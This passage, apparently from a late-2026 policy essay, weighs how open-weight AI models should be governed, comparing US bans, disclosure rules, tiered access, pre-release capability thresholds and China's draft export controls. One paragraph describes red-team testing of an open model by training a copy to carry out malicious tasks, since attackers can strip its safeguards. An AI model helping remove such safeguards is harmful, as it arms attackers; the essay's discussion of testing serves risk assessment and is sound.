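Publishing a dangerous model is therefore a much worse mistake than withholding a safe one. A developer that withholds a safe model can publish it a month later, and users lose only that month's benefit, but a developer that publishes a dangerous model cannot undo the release. In cybersecurity, the harm may shrink over time, because an old model becomes less useful to attackers as defenders repair the flaws it can find. The harm shrinks much less in biology, where instructions for making a pathogen could still work ten years later.

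But the open weights that make GLM-5.2 impossible to recall also let Hugging Face rely on it. The team needed no one's approval to use the model, and no company or government could have switched it off during the response. No design can give responders a model that works without permission and also keep that model from attackers. To this extent, the conflict comes from the aims themselves, and drafters can only decide which models are worth the risk.

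### A national ban and the people it would bind

A ban on using Chinese open-weight models would bind people who obey American law, but criminals and foreign intelligence services could still download the models from sites in other countries. In Amodei's words, "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Hugging Face, an American company, would have had to obey the ban. If Congress also forbade American sites to host the weights, some amateur attackers might give up, but more serious ones would find a copy elsewhere.

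Officials have other reasons to dislike Chinese models, such as the fear that sensitive data will reach Beijing. That fear applies mainly to models that run on a Chinese company's servers. Hugging Face kept its data in-house by running the model on its own machines, although hidden flaws in the weights could still be a danger even in a model run locally.

The government could instead stop American developers from publishing their weights. This would bind the people who decide whether to publish, but only in one country. An article in Just Security argues that it would probably not slow China down, and that universities, start-ups and foreign governments would build on Chinese models instead. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at certain points, the clearest being before publication,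 because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A rule that applied before publication would have to cover China's developers as well as America's.

### Tests and thresholds before release

Several proposals would leave most models open and restrict only the most dangerous. An August article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models a terrible idea but argues against exempting them from the duty to reduce risk, since their ordinary use carries foreseeable dangers too. Amodei wants both open and closed models tested for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups.

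Özcan and colleagues propose tiered access, with most models staying open to everyone. Above a set level of danger, only vetted researchers could download a model's weights, much as only approved users can access medical databases such as UK Biobank. Others could run the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

The table compares how these rules would have treated Hugging Face and how they would treat attackers.

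| Rule | Could Hugging Face have used GLM-5.2? | Would it keep a dangerous open-weight model from attackers? |
|---|---|---|
| American ban on using Chinese models | No | No |
| Tests before release in the United States only | Yes | Only if the model is American |
| Tests before release in every country with leading developers | Yes, if the model had passed | Yes, unless someone steals the weights |
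| Downloads for vetted users only | Yes, if vetted beforehand | Until one user leaks them |
| Sandbox access only | Not on its own machines | Yes, unless someone steals the weights |

Vetted downloads would come closest to what Hugging Face needed, because its team could have kept the logs in-house. But each approved user adds another place from which the weights could leak, and a single leak would make the model available to anyone.

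Whether a model passes tests before release depends on where the threshold is. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more testing and trained a copy to carry out malicious tasks, to see what an attacker might do with it. This was sensible, since testing an open-weight model with its safeguards on reveals little about what it will do once someone removes them. OpenAI then published the model because it was not "substantially" more dangerous than others already available. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard shifts with each release. If every developer applied it, each new model could be slightly more dangerous than the last and none would fail. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

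A fixed threshold would avoid that. A regulator could ask, for example, whether a model can take over a defended company network unaided, or whether it lets a person with ordinary training make a dangerous pathogen. An ability threshold also makes more sense here than a FLOP threshold, because distillation can produce a capable model with little computing. For cybersecurity, the regulator could lift the restriction once defenders had used the model for some months and fixed the vulnerabilities it found. For biology, lifting the restriction might never be safe. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may not fit any safe tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

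That would increase the power of the companies and governments that did have them. The harm would be much smaller than under a general ban, because businesses could still build on open models below the threshold. But a company with a closed model has a commercial interest in a low threshold for its open competitors. The people who set the threshold should not work for either side and would need to publish their reasons.

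### American policy at the end of 2026

American policy has moved slowly and has not moved towards such tests for open models. An executive order of June 2026 lets the government obtain certain models up to 30 days before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites American media, the White House gave companies a testing framework on 4 August. It is voluntary and covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. American open-weight models are excluded for now, but officials may add them if their abilities improve sharply.

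If the framework had to start with either open or closed models, open models would make more sense. A developer can still correct a closed model after release, so a missed danger there does less harm. The best defence of the framework is that the closed models were more capable in August. That defence will weaken each time an open-weight developer catches up with a model the government thought worth testing.

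The US government has not banned Chinese models either. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put any of their developers on the Entity List over distillation and had no general policy against distillation. The government relied on limits on its own purchases, while companies such as Anthropic made their models harder to distil.

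The latest idea is to make US companies disclose that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report from 18 November, says the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring a statement on company websites. This would apply to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Officials hope publicity will discourage the use of Chinese models without a new restriction that could anger industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

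A disclosure requirement would have let Hugging Face use GLM-5.2, so it would harm defenders less than a ban. It might still discourage a cautious company from keeping a Chinese model ready for emergencies, and it would have no effect on attackers.

### China's draft export rules

China's government has begun to regulate what its developers send abroad. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that officials had been discussing limits with Alibaba and other companies since June, with options ranging from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. The draft that the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October is much closer to simple registration.

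The proposed revision would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of those whose export the state bans or restricts. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) gives the commerce ministry's explanation of the changes. AI that generates and mutates malicious code would be banned from export, and AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence. Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, more or less as soon as the developer applied. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces.

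*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) describes a further limit based on training data. Developers could not export models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category under Chinese law, and would face restrictions on models trained on "important data", whatever their size. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting a listed technology. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to publish their models.

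The exemption would cover GLM-5.2 and every other model that is already public. This is realistic, because the ministry could not retrieve them. But the exemption can also tempt developers to publish before the rules take effect. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, became downloadable while the draft was open for comment. There is no evidence that Z.ai hurried for this reason, and it had little need to, because licences for open-source releases would be almost automatic.

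Deciding what counts as a banned technology is harder. A general-purpose model that can repair software can usually also find vulnerabilities and write malicious code. If officials treated every such model as a malicious-code generator, they would stop the publication of China's best models and deprive foreign defenders of their main fallback. Banning only specialised tools would still let attackers download a general model that does the same work. The drafters of the 2013 intrusion software controls had the same difficulty when they defined a technology by what it does. The promise of automatic licences suggests that Beijing prefers the narrower reading, at least for now.

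The Chinese draft is also nearly the reverse of the June order on the Claude models, in which the American government cut off foreigners' access to two models whose weights Anthropic had never published. The draft would not restrict access but would regulate the transfer of the technology itself, which is the right thing to control if the worry is that nobody can undo a release. But officials would grant the licence automatically, without testing whether the model is dangerous, so the Chinese government would get a record of what its companies publish and little protection against a mistaken release.

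Testing would fill that gap only if both countries did it, since attackers can download a model from whichever country published it. The ministry says it wants to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A shared test of whether models can help someone make biological weapons would be a sensible first subject for the dialogue, because a pandemic would endanger both countries and the case for open release is weakest for models that can give such help.
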